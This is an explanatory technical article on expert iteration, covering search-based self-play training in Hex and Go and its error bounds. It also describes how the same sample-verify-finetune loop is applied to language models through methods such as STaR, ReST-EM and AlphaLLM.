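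The second method looks for such positions during play. A separate policy is trained with REINFORCE to steer games towards positions with large disagreements, and it has a 10% weight in each choice of move.

Soemers and colleagues tested these changes in 14 board games, including Hex, draughts and Reversi, with 800 simulations per move. They ranked the agents separately as first and second player in each game. Weighting by game length came top in 9 of these 28 rankings, while unmodified expert iteration came top in 3. Prioritised replay gave a small advantage early in training. Steering towards disagreement made the agents weaker on average. The team doesn't explain why, but the steering may have filled the data with positions that rarely arise in normal play, the problem DAgger was designed to avoid.

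After 51 training games, a combination of all three methods won between 60% and 85% of its matches against the unmodified version in 5 of the 14 games tested. By the end of training, at 200 games, its average advantage was small, and the unmodified version was well ahead in two of the 14. The training runs were short and used simple linear policies instead of neural networks, and each method had only one run per game. The results are decent evidence that reweighting can speed up early training, but weak evidence about its effect on a large network trained on millions of positions.

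### Writing a search out as text

Visit shares suit a network that has one output for each move. A language model produces text, so Molfetta and colleagues developed Self-Play Search Distillation, which describes the results of a search in sentences. They worked with four board games: Connect Four, a simplified Othello, the domino-placing game Domineering, and Tic-Tac-Chess, a version of noughts and crosses with moving pieces. For each game, they trained a MuZero-style program through self-play and then froze it. This program is the expert. It plays both sides of each game after a random opening of up to eight moves, runs 50 simulations at each position, and stores the record

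$$m(s)=\big(s,\;A(s),\;a^*,\;\pi^E,\;v^E,\;B\big).$$

The entries are the position, its legal moves, the chosen move, the visit shares, the estimated value of the position, and branches for up to eight of the possible moves. Each branch has a visit count, a continuation, and a value if the search has one.

A second program then replays the record using the rules of the game. It rejects the whole record if the board or the list of legal moves doesn't match, or if the chosen move is illegal. If only an alternative move fails, the program removes that branch. It includes a win, loss or draw only if the replay reached the end of the game.

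The resulting text names the chosen move. The program adds a comparison with the most-visited alternative only if the chosen move's value is at least 0.05 higher or its replay ends in a better result. It can also add one reply by the opponent. The values and visit counts help select this material but never appear in the text.

In one Connect Four example, the text says that column 4 is better than the tempting column 7 and that the opponent's reply in column 1 doesn't end the game, then gives column 4 as the answer. Every move in it is legal, but it doesn't explain why column 4 is better. The replay check confirms that the text describes the game accurately, but the quality of the advice depends on the expert.

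The full data set has 15,600 examples. Four-fifths are requests for a move, and the rest are factual questions about the board, such as whether a move is legal or how many winning threats the opponent has.

Molfetta and colleagues trained language models on this material both by ordinary fine-tuning on the text and by on-policy self-distillation. In self-distillation, the model is given only the position and generates its own answer. A frozen teacher model, which is also given the search text, computes next-token probabilities at each step of that answer, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. As with DAgger, the reasoning is that a model trained only on the expert's text gets no guidance for the different, and often worse, answers it starts itself.

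They also ran a control that used self-distillation with text from a simple rule-based program that does no search. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model that has not been tuned to follow instructions. The mathematics score is the average over six problem sets, and the win rate is for 15 board games that were not in the training data.

| Training | Mathematics | Win rate in new games | Legal moves |
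|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 15% | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuning on search text | 30.3 | 20% | 34.9% |
| Self-distillation, rule-based text | 33.9 | 35% | 70.1% |
| Self-distillation, search text | 36.6 | 45% | 75.1% |

Search accounts for little of the rise from 24.1 to 36.6, which is striking for a model that trained only on board games. The rule-based control achieved 9.8 of the 12.5 points, and search text added the other 2.7. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two sets of text cover different positions. The same training settings scored 31.9 in separate tuning runs with a different evaluation set-up, so the details of the evaluation can apparently shift the score by more than search did.

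Larger models gained much less. Qwen3-8B rose from 48.3 to 51.4 with its reasoning mode off, and the control reached 51.0. With reasoning on, it went from 74.9 to 75.0, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.5 to 19.2. This may be because the small base model mostly learned to work through a problem and put its final answer in the required format, which it would learn from any of these texts. The evidence for better play is stronger, since some models trained on the search text also outperformed the control in unfamiliar games.

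Self-Play Search Distillation covers only the imitation half of expert iteration. A self-play loop produced the experts, but they stay fixed while the language model learns from them. The language model never guides a later search, so improving it can't lead to a stronger expert.

### What the record leaves out

Visit shares don't show how long the search was. A move with 60% of 10,000 visits looks the same in the training data as one with 60% of 50, although the first result is far more reliable. Within a single search, the estimated value of a move with 2,000 visits is also more reliable than that of a move with two.

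Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, use this information to calculate an improved policy. They multiply each move's prior by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat A(a)}{\eta(a)}\right),\qquad \eta(a)=\beta\,\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2(a)}{\tau^2},$$

and rescale the results to add up to 1. $\hat A(a)$ is the move's advantage, meaning its estimated value minus the average under the current policy. The variance $\sigma^2(a)$ measures the uncertainty of that estimate and shrinks as visits accumulate. The constant $\tau^2$ sets how large the true advantages tend to be, and $\beta$ controls how closely the result stays to the prior. With $\beta=0.1$, an advantage of 0.2 multiplies the prior by 7.4 if the estimate is exact, but only by 2.7 if $\sigma^2$ equals $\tau^2$.

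The standard Gumbel method uses a single level of confidence for all the moves in a position, based on the number of visits to the most-visited move. On 9×9 Go, replacing it with a separate level for each move gained 108 Elo points, averaged over five training runs. The lead grew to 277 points when Oren and colleagues added a network output that predicts the value of each move. The standard method became weaker with the same addition, perhaps because it could not discount unreliable predictions. The new formula also guides the search itself, so the better training target accounts for only part of the gain.

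Much more information is lost below the root. If the top move received 6,000 of 10,000 visits, the search has also examined the position after that move about 6,000 times and compared the opponent's replies. The Hex program discards those results. Soemers and colleagues' program reuses that part of the tree to start its next search, but still stores only the visit shares at the root.

The lower branches of the search tree often contain the reason for a decision. A search may spend 500 simulations discovering that an attractive move loses to one precise reply, but the training data records only that the move received 5% of the visits. The apprentice can learn from this to avoid the move, but it learns the winning reply only if the program also runs a separate search from the position where that reply is available.

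Text can preserve the reply, but Self-Play Search Distillation drops the numbers, so its examples don't show whether the choice between two columns was close. Methods that train on whole successful answers usually omit the failed attempts as well.

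## What repetition achieved in Hex and Go, and what limits it

Even with such condensed training records, repeated rounds of expert iteration produced players that beat strong existing programs in Hex and Go. But a round doesn't always improve the player. Policy iteration, the older algorithm on which expert iteration is based, helps explain why repetition works and when it stops working.

### Batch and online training in Hex

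Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE on a 9×9 board, using the form of REINFORCE that had trained the original AlphaGo's policy network. Every run started from the strongest network in their imitation experiments, and none used a value network. They ran each method five times and tested three versions of expert iteration:

- The batch version ran three rounds. Each round searched 243,000 positions and trained a fresh network on those alone.
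- The first online version added 24,300 positions per round and trained on the most recent 243,000.
- The second online version kept all its data and enlarged the dataset by 10% in each round.

Expert iteration learned stronger policies than REINFORCE and learned them faster. It improved in every round, with little difference between runs. Both online versions clearly beat the batch version, and keeping all the data was marginally better than keeping only the latest.

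An online expert gets a better apprentice after 24,300 searches instead of 243,000, so better moves enter the data sooner. But some of the data comes from older, weaker experts. Growing the dataset by 10% per round limits this, because about half the positions always come from the last seven or eight rounds. It also keeps retraining from taking up more and more of the running time, as it would if each round added a fixed number of positions.

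The team attributes the steady progress to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so avoids plans that beat only the current opponent. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They also measured training time in network evaluations, which leaves out the random playouts, so the advantage over REINFORCE would probably be smaller if measured in hours.

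### The value network and the matches with MoHex

In a longer online run, the team trained only a policy network until they had about 550,000 positions. The latest apprentice then played each position to the end of the game, and the team used the results to train a combined policy and value network. The combined network made the expert substantially stronger. The team searched another 7.4 million positions with it and also continued the policy-only run for the same length of time. The run with value estimates ended up much stronger than the policy-only run.

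Apprentices from late in training, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. In the imitation experiments, the network had only matched the fixed search it copied. In expert iteration, the expert kept improving, so the apprentice could surpass the earlier experts it had learned from.

The finished agent then played MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009, with the help of a hand-built theorem prover that removes provably inferior moves from the search. The agent used 10,000 simulations per move in every match. It won 75.3% of games when MoHex also used 10,000, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. When MoHex could run its endgame solver and had 4 seconds per move, more than six times as long as the agent took, the agent won 55.6%.

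In the match against 100,000 simulations, each program played black once from each of the 81 opening moves, for 162 games in total. Many of these openings heavily favour one colour, which pulls the result towards an even split, so the 59.3% may understate the difference in strength.

Anthony and colleagues' agent played MoHex 1.0, which they rate about 250 Elo points below MoHex 2.0 on an 11×11 board. They say the gap is usually slightly smaller on smaller boards. The agent's 75.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 190 points, so MoHex 2.0 could have been at least a match for it with equal simulations. Anthony and colleagues conclude that the agent was competitive with the best search programs, but they couldn't say whether it was better, especially on the 11×11 and 13×13 boards typical of tournaments. An early version of their paper named MoHex 2.0 as the opponent by mistake, because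 they had followed out-of-date documentation. The 2019 agent that later beat MoHex 2.0 also played on 9×9.

### AlphaGo Zero's training cycle

AlphaGo Zero runs three processes at once. One plays games, one trains the network on them, and one decides whether the newly trained network should take over the playing.

The best network so far plays both sides of 25,000 games per round, with 1,600 simulations per move. For the first 30 moves of each game, it picks moves at random, with probabilities proportional to their visit counts. After that it plays the most-visited move. The program resigns hopeless games to save computation, but plays a tenth of all games to the end so that it can keep mistaken resignations below 5%.

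The training process draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi(a)\log p(a)+c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

$z$ is the game's result for the player to move, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $v$ is the network's estimate of it. The middle term is the visit-share loss, where $\pi$ denotes the search's visit shares and $p$ the network's move probabilities. The last term penalizes large parameters to limit overfitting.

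After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best, both using the full search. It replaces the current best only if it wins more than 55% of them. Silver and colleagues set this margin so that a network would not be promoted by luck. A network of equal strength would pass only about 2% of the time. One that was 20 Elo points better would still fail about four times in five. But training continues after a failure, so small gains can add up until a later version passes.

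The first run started from random play, lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. At the end of the run, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A network of the same design trained on human games was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

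A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm, but it started from human games and also relied on handcrafted features and playouts. The result shows that human knowledge was unnecessary for this level of play, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the human games because the programs differed in other ways too.

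In a tournament with 5 seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero's network reached 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. Search therefore added more than 2,100 points, even after 29 million games of training.

### How the systems differ

AlphaGo Zero and the Hex program share the same loop but differ in many details.

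| | Hex program | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | Plain MCTS | Search guided by a random network |
| Simulations per move | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| Evaluating new positions | Random playouts, later with a value network | Value network only |
| Source of value targets | Games between apprentices | Games between experts |
| Positions kept | One per game | All |
| Network in each new round | Starts again from random parameters | Continues from the previous ones |
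| Noise at the root | No | Yes |
| Test for a new network | None | More than 55% of 400 games |
| Largest network | 13 convolutional layers | 79 layers |

Anthony and colleagues say that starting from plain MCTS was not essential but saved a lot of computation. They found no need for a test between rounds, and it would have taken too long relative to their training time.

AlphaZero also omits the test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that trains continually and always plays with its latest parameters. AlphaGo Zero had used Go's symmetry by training on eight rotated and reflected copies of each position. AlphaZero does not, because such copies would be wrong in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. It uses the same search settings for every game, apart from scaling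 the root noise, and its value estimate predicts the average result so that it can account for draws.

AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. It had played 21 million training games with 800 simulations per move, roughly twice AlphaGo Zero's total simulations if the games were of similar length. The result shows that the loop can work without the test or the symmetry, but not whether either would have helped.

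### Why repetition improves the policy

Policy iteration alternates between calculating the value of each action, assuming the current policy makes every later decision, and changing the policy to prefer the best action in each situation. Suppose a player wins 50% of games from a position with its usual move, but would win 60% by playing a different move once and then continuing as before. Adopting the new move improves its results from that position. Making all such changes together can't make the policy worse anywhere, because each one leads to positions where the player now does at least as well as before.

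Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as an approximate version of this algorithm. The search improves the policy, and the results of complete games measure how good the improved policy is. The method is approximate because the network has to reproduce the improved policy and its evaluation from a limited number of examples.

The search also looks several steps ahead, where ordinary policy iteration looks only one. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) analyzes the benefit using a discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1 that reduces a reward for each step of delay. With exact values and a perfect search of $h$ steps, each round multiplies the largest gap to the best possible policy by at most $\gamma^h$. If $\gamma=0.99$, the gap shrinks by at least 1% per round with a one-step search and by nearly 10% or more with a ten-step search.

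Deeper lookahead requires more computation in each round. An empty 9×9 Hex board has about 510,000 possible sequences of three moves, so 10,000 simulations can't cover them all. MCTS has to sample, so the guarantee for a perfect search no longer applies directly.

Self-play adds another difficulty, because the opponent changes along with the player. Winnicki proves in her 2024 thesis, *The Role of Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, that policy iteration for two-player games of this kind can fail to converge without lookahead, and that adding lookahead can make it converge.

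### How errors limit the final policy

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the value estimates, and $\delta$ the most by which the chosen action can fall short of the best one according to those estimates. The classical bound for approximate policy iteration, which goes back to a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, is

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\|V^*-V^{\pi_k}\|\le\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon+\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

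$V^*$ is the value of the best possible policy, and $V^{\pi_k}$ is the value of the policy in round $k$. The left side is the largest amount, in any situation, by which the second can still fall short of the first after many rounds. The policy may keep changing within this limit and never settle.

Early errors matter less than later ones. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) gives a bound for a finite number of rounds in which the initial shortfall shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each round, as does the weight on each past error. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) gives a long-run bound that depends only on errors that remain late in training. In this analysis, starting from random play adds rounds but doesn't lower the level the policy can eventually reach.

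Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding bound for a search of $h$ steps:

$$\frac{2\gamma^h\varepsilon+\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^h)}.$$

With $h=1$, this is the classical bound. The table shows how much each kind of error contributes when $\gamma=0.99$ and both errors are 0.01. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 100.

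| Search depth $h$ | From value errors | From search errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 100 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

With a one-step search, the bound is larger than any possible shortfall, so it guarantees nothing. As the search deepens, the contribution from value errors falls towards zero, but the contribution from search errors never drops below 1. A deep search can therefore make up for a poor value network, but its own bad choices still limit the result. These are worst-case figures, and real programs may do much better.

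The bound also assumes that the value errors stay limited from round to round. Winnicki and colleagues show that this can fail. In their example, two situations have estimated values $\theta$ and $2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the only adjustable number. To update the estimates, the algorithm follows the current policy for $m$ steps and uses the old estimate for everything after that. Fitting $\theta$ to the results multiplies it by at least $1.2\gamma^m$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $m=10$, $\theta$ grows by at least 8% every round, without limit.

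More lookahead or a larger $m$ prevents this. In their experiments on a 25×25 grid, the algorithm often needed more than 30 steps of lookahead or an $m$ above 30 when the inputs describing each square were random numbers, and far fewer steps when the inputs were informative. The proofs cover value estimates that are linear in the inputs, so they don't apply directly to deep networks.

Lookahead can also increase error if only the policy benefits from it. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, studied programs that choose actions with an $h$-step search but use the old value estimates after following the new policy for $m$ steps. Each round can then multiply the largest error by up to $\gamma^m+\gamma^h$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and both numbers set to 10, that is 1.81, and they constructed a case that reaches the limit exactly. They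 fix this by using the values that the search has already calculated for the positions just below the root, which reduces the maximum factor to $\gamma^h$.

AlphaGo Zero discards those values, but it has another protection because it trains on the results of games rather than on its own earlier estimates. This makes $m$ effectively the whole game, so the $\gamma^m$ term disappears.

### Dual Policy Iteration

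The classical bound describes one policy, while expert iteration has two. Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Policy Iteration*, analyse the expert and apprentice together. In each round, the expert is the best policy that the search can find within a set distance of the current apprentice. The new apprentice may then move only a limited distance, $\beta$, from the old one. They prove that

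$$\text{gain}\ge\Delta+\frac{|A|}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\beta\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$\Delta$ is the expert's lead over the current apprentice. $|A|$ is the average amount by which the new apprentice's actions improve on the expert's in situations the current apprentice reaches, if the expert takes over after each action. The last term allows for the new apprentice reaching different situations, and $\kappa$ is the largest one-step difference from the expert in any situation.

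For example, let $\gamma=0.9$, $\Delta=2$, $|A|=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.5$. With $\beta=0.02$, the guaranteed gain is $2+1-1=2$. With $\beta=0.1$, the last term rises to 5, so the apprentice is no longer guaranteed to improve, although it still might.

An older method, conservative policy iteration, also takes small steps but has no separate expert, so its guarantee lacks $\Delta$. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, finds that this guarantee can be arbitrarily better than that of ordinary approximate policy iteration, but that with such small steps the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Search offers a way to gain more per round.

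The middle term is a gain only if the apprentice can at least match the expert. If the network isn't flexible enough, or $\beta$ is too small, for the apprentice to do so, this term can become a loss and cancel the expert's advantage. When the apprentice can match the expert, Sun and colleagues' method may even help it surpass the expert because, unlike plain copying, the method teaches it which actions would work best if the expert played on afterwards.

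The tests covered ten randomly generated decision problems and simulated control tasks such as flying a helicopter. The method needed fewer samples than the methods it was compared with, though each round took longer. The experts in these tests used learned models and control theory instead of tree search, so the results support the general scheme more than its use in board games.

### Where progress stalls

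Progress stops if the search no longer improves on the apprentice. In the 2019 Hex run that used Policy Gradient Search as the expert, the expert's lead over the apprentice fell from 466 Elo points early in training to 166 at the end. A small lead can mean that the apprentice is close to perfect play, which no search can improve on, or that the search is too short to find the apprentice's mistakes.

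Sun and colleagues prove that the current policy is close to the best possible if neither the expert nor the new apprentice can improve much on it. The proof requires the starting situations to cover those that the best policy would reach. Hex and Go games start from an empty board, which covers almost none of those situations, so the theorem provides no guarantee for these games.

Search quality has a cumulative effect. Anthony and colleagues found in 2019 that small differences between experts grew into large differences between the agents those experts trained. Stronger search therefore improves the current round and also produces a better apprentice to guide the next one.

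A strong expert helps little if the network can't reproduce its decisions. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games and combined each with the same search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's network design with a residual one, which has shortcuts between layers, added more than 600 Elo points. Using one network for both policy and value added about 600 more. Since the training games were the same, these gains came entirely from how well the network learned from them and how quickly it ran. In an earlier experiment on Atari video games, which Anthony and colleagues cite, a network played much worse than the MCTS expert it imitated, even after training on 800,000 of the expert's moves.

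Accumulating errors are harder to spot, because the expert and apprentice can keep agreeing while both get worse. Matches against a fixed outside opponent or earlier versions would reveal the decline. AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test provides some protection, although it compares each network only with the current best. Silver and colleagues saw none of the oscillation or sudden forgetting they expected from earlier research, and the Hex runs were also stable, without such a test. The rules of the games probably explain much of this stability, since they give a correct result for every finished game, however poor the network's own estimates are.

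## Language models: sampling and checking in place of tree search

A language model can go through the same loop as the Hex apprentice, with an answer key or unit tests in place of the rules of Hex. The simplest version needs no tree search, and each round has four steps.

1. The current model writes $k$ separate answers to every training question, including its working.
2. The verifier marks each answer as right or wrong, usually from the final result alone.
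3. The program discards the wrong answers and fine-tunes a model on the rest.
4. The new model writes the answers in the next round.

### An expert made by filtering

Let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts answer $y$ to question $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. The accepted answers are random draws from

$$q(y|x)=\frac{\pi(y|x)\,c(x,y)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,c(x,y).$$

Here $\pi$ is the apprentice and $p(x)$ is its success rate on the question. The expert $q$ is the apprentice with its wrong answers removed. Suppose the apprentice solves a problem by algebra 15% of the time, by trial and error 5% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. After filtering, the two methods have probabilities of 75% and 25%. The ratio is still three to one because the verifier accepts every correct answer, whichever method produced it.

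Filtering can only select from what the apprentice wrote, unlike a search that tries every move. With 32 samples, a question with a 20% success rate almost always gets at least one correct answer, but one with a 1% success rate gets none about 72% of the time. The apprentice can improve on questions that get no correct answers only if training on the ones it has solved carries over to them.

### The expectation-maximisation reading

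*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives its version of this loop, ReST-EM, from expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the observed event is success, and the hidden part is the answer that led to it. The aim is to raise $\log p_\theta(x)$, the logarithm of the success rate for a model with parameters $\theta$.

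Their derivation covers any non-negative reward. With a reward of 0 or 1, it reduces to a short inequality. For any distribution $q$ over correct answers,

$$\log p_\theta(x)\ \ge\ -\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi_\theta),$$

where KL again measures how far apart two distributions are. EM raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps:

- The E-step keeps the model fixed and chooses the best $q$. This is the filtered distribution above, and it makes the two sides equal.
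- The M-step keeps $q$ fixed and changes $\theta$ to bring the model closer to it. This is the same as maximising the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ over the accepted answers, which is ordinary fine-tuning.

If the success rate is 20%, both sides start at $\log 0.2=-1.61$. If fine-tuning then raises the right-hand side to −1.2, the new success rate must be at least $e^{-1.2}$, or about 30%.

With many questions, the guarantee covers the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$, so the success rate on a particular question can still fall. It does not apply to questions outside the training set. It also requires the exact $q$, but in practice the program has a few dozen samples.

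The objective that ReST-EM maximises in practice is slightly different:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[c(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

This leaves out the division by $p(x)$, so a question with a 90% success rate gets nine times the weight of one with a 10% success rate. With 32 samples each, the first would supply about 29 training examples and the second about 3. Singh and colleagues keep at most 10 correct answers per question, which reduces the imbalance to about three to one.

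### The first step is a policy gradient

When fine-tuning starts from the model that wrote the answers, the gradient of $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p_\theta(x)\big].$$

The second equality holds because $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$. The middle expression is the REINFORCE update with a 0/1 reward and no baseline, and the last is the direction in which the average success rate rises fastest. So the first step of fine-tuning is, on average, a policy-gradient step.

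Expert iteration then keeps training on the same batch. This makes data collection much simpler for a large model, but later training steps use increasingly out-of-date samples.

ReST-EM also restarts training from the original base model each round. From the second round on, the answers come from a different model than the one being trained, so even the first training step of the round is not an exact policy gradient step.

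### STaR and its hints

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already run this kind of loop on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"). They cite expert iteration as an inspiration and point out the link to policy gradients. STaR starts with about ten worked examples in the prompt. For each training question, the model writes a rationale (its reasoning in words) and an answer, picking the most probable token at each step instead of drawing several random samples. STaR keeps the rationales that lead to the right answer, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats the process until performance stops improving.

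A question that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing to this loop. STaR therefore adds a second attempt with the correct answer marked in the prompt. For a question about where people put grapes just before checking out, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model writes a rationale leading to it. STaR then deletes the hint and trains the model as if it had found the answer unaided.

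In the EM reading, the hint is a different way to sample from $q$. It makes the model more likely to generate successful rationales, whereas filtering only selects them after sampling. But a rationale written backwards from the answer may not resemble one that the model could have produced without seeing the answer. Singh and colleagues dropped hints because in early experiments they led to many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

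The table gives STaR's accuracy in percent on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and GSM8K (primary-school word problems).

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR came close to a fine-tuned GPT-3, which scored 73.0% with 30 times as many parameters. Hints raised the share of training questions with a usable rationale from about 70% to 87%. On GSM8K, hints added usable rationales for only 0.5% of the questions, which probably explains why they made so little difference there.

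Hints helped most clearly in adding whole numbers. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums, and a single round with hints raised this to 32%. Without hints, the model made little progress on sums of one length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. STaR also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. The older and smaller GPT-2 couldn't get started even on arithmetic.

### ReST-EM at a larger scale

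ReST-EM replaced STaR's single answer with many random samples and used Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 64 for each of 2,342 introductory programming tasks from the APPS dataset. Accuracy on unseen MATH problems rose by about 6 percentage points, with slightly larger gains for the larger model. Accuracy on APPS rose by a similar amount, almost entirely in the first round, and a second round made the results worse.

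They also tested whether repeating the rounds helped beyond adding data. One round with three times as many samples per MATH problem reached 40.3%, while three ordinary rounds with the same total number of samples reached 41.9%. The improved models in later rounds probably solved problems that the base model had missed. But these are single training runs, and in another of their experiments 4,000 training questions gave a slightly worse result than 2,000, so the 1.6-point gap could be partly luck.

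Restarting from the base model gave no better results on APPS than continuing from the previous round's model, but it gave much better results on HumanEval, a different set of programming tasks.

### Bringing back the tree

Singh and colleagues suggested that future work could put a real search back into the sampling step, and others soon tried. Searching a tree of text requires a definition of a node, a way to judge an unfinished answer, and a rule for turning the finished tree into training data.

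If each node is a single token, the tree branches at every token, and a 300-token solution is 300 levels deep. AlphaLLM, the system in *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2024), uses longer pieces of text, called options, as nodes. For GSM8K, an option ends at a line break, and for MATH, it ends at a line break that follows a formula. On MATH, options scored 45.4%, compared with 44.1% for sentence-level nodes, and needed about a quarter fewer simulations.

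AlphaLLM also varies how many continuations each node can have. It allows more when their values differ widely from the node's own value, because the choice of continuation matters more there. The search merges continuations that are nearly identical.

An unfinished solution has no result to check, so AlphaLLM scores it with three trained models called critics. To train them, the team generated 50 attempts at each question and checked the final answers. One critic predicts the eventual result from the text so far, much like the value network in Go. Another scores the latest step. The third scores complete solutions, so a smaller model first quickly writes the rest of the answer, as in a traditional playout. Letting this third critic run mathematical software raised accuracy on MATH from 38.8% to 44.1%.

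The training data includes only the path that the critics rate highest in each tree, and only if its score passes a threshold. The training questions are synthetic and the filter does not use an answer key, so the critics also act as the verifier. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the starting and trained models, with and without search at test time. Both starting models had 70 billion parameters.

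| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no search | 57.8 | 20.7 |
| Trained model, no search | 73.7 | 23.6 |
| Starting model with search | 88.9 | 48.7 |
| Trained model with search | 92.0 | 51.0 |

Search improved the starting model by 31 points on GSM8K and 28 on MATH. Without search, the trained model kept about half of that gain on GSM8K and a tenth on MATH. The expert was therefore still far ahead of the apprentice, and imitation was the weaker step in the loop. MATH had only one round of training, with 5,900 questions, and more training might have closed some of the gap. On GSM8K, training on paths from the tree beat training on the best of several complete samples, which is evidence that the tree itself was useful.

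*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) keeps more of each search tree. Each node is a reasoning step, and a PUCT rule with a penalty on long steps selects among the nodes. The value of a position combines the final result (1 for correct, −1 for incorrect) with the model's estimate of the probability that the reasoning so far is right.

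At each level of the tree, they take the steps with the highest and lowest values and train on the pair. The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. With $N_w$ visits to the better step and $N_l$ to the worse, the loss is

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta h)-\alpha\log\sigma(-\beta h),\qquad \alpha=\frac{N_l}{N_w+N_l}.$$

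Here $h$ measures how much more the model now favours the better step than a reference model does, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The visit counts determine how strongly the loss favours the better step in each pair. With 30 visits to the better step and 10 to the other, $\alpha$ is 0.25. With equal counts, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the pair teaches no preference.

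Xie and colleagues also prove that training on a fixed set of pairs can fail to correct a mistake the current model makes often, if the model that generated the pairs almost never makes it. DAgger collects fresh situations for a similar reason. Starting from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, Xie and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 75.9% to 81.8% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 34.7% on MATH. The MATH result isn't pure self-improvement, because they added reference solutions to the training data for tasks where the starting model was weak.

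rStar-Math, by Guan and colleagues, reported the highest scores of these systems. As *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it, every step contains an explanation and a piece of Python code, and the search checks the step by running the code. Both the model that writes steps and the model that scores them learn from the results. Over four rounds, starting from 747,000 problems, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 90.0% on MATH and solved 53.3% of problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) discusses rStar-Math among methods that search while answering. Its scores therefore probably combine search and training, and AlphaLLM's results show how different the two can be.

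### DeepSeek's failed attempt

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search while developing its reasoning model R1 and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects, sets out the reasons in DeepSeek's report:

- The space of possible texts is exponentially larger than that of chess. DeepSeek limited how many continuations a node could have, but this could trap the search in a poor line of reasoning.
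- The search needs a model that can value unfinished answers, and such a model is hard to train. Without a good one, the apprentice can't keep improving through its own search.

Limiting the number of continuations can make the search miss the step it needs. If the step that leads to a solution has a probability of 5% and the search samples five continuations, it misses that step 77% of the time, and running more simulations below the node can't recover it. This problem doesn't arise in Hex, because the search can list all the legal moves. Later methods for language models try to shrink the search space. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes one that restricts the search to sensible steps and another that compresses earlier reasoning into a short summary.

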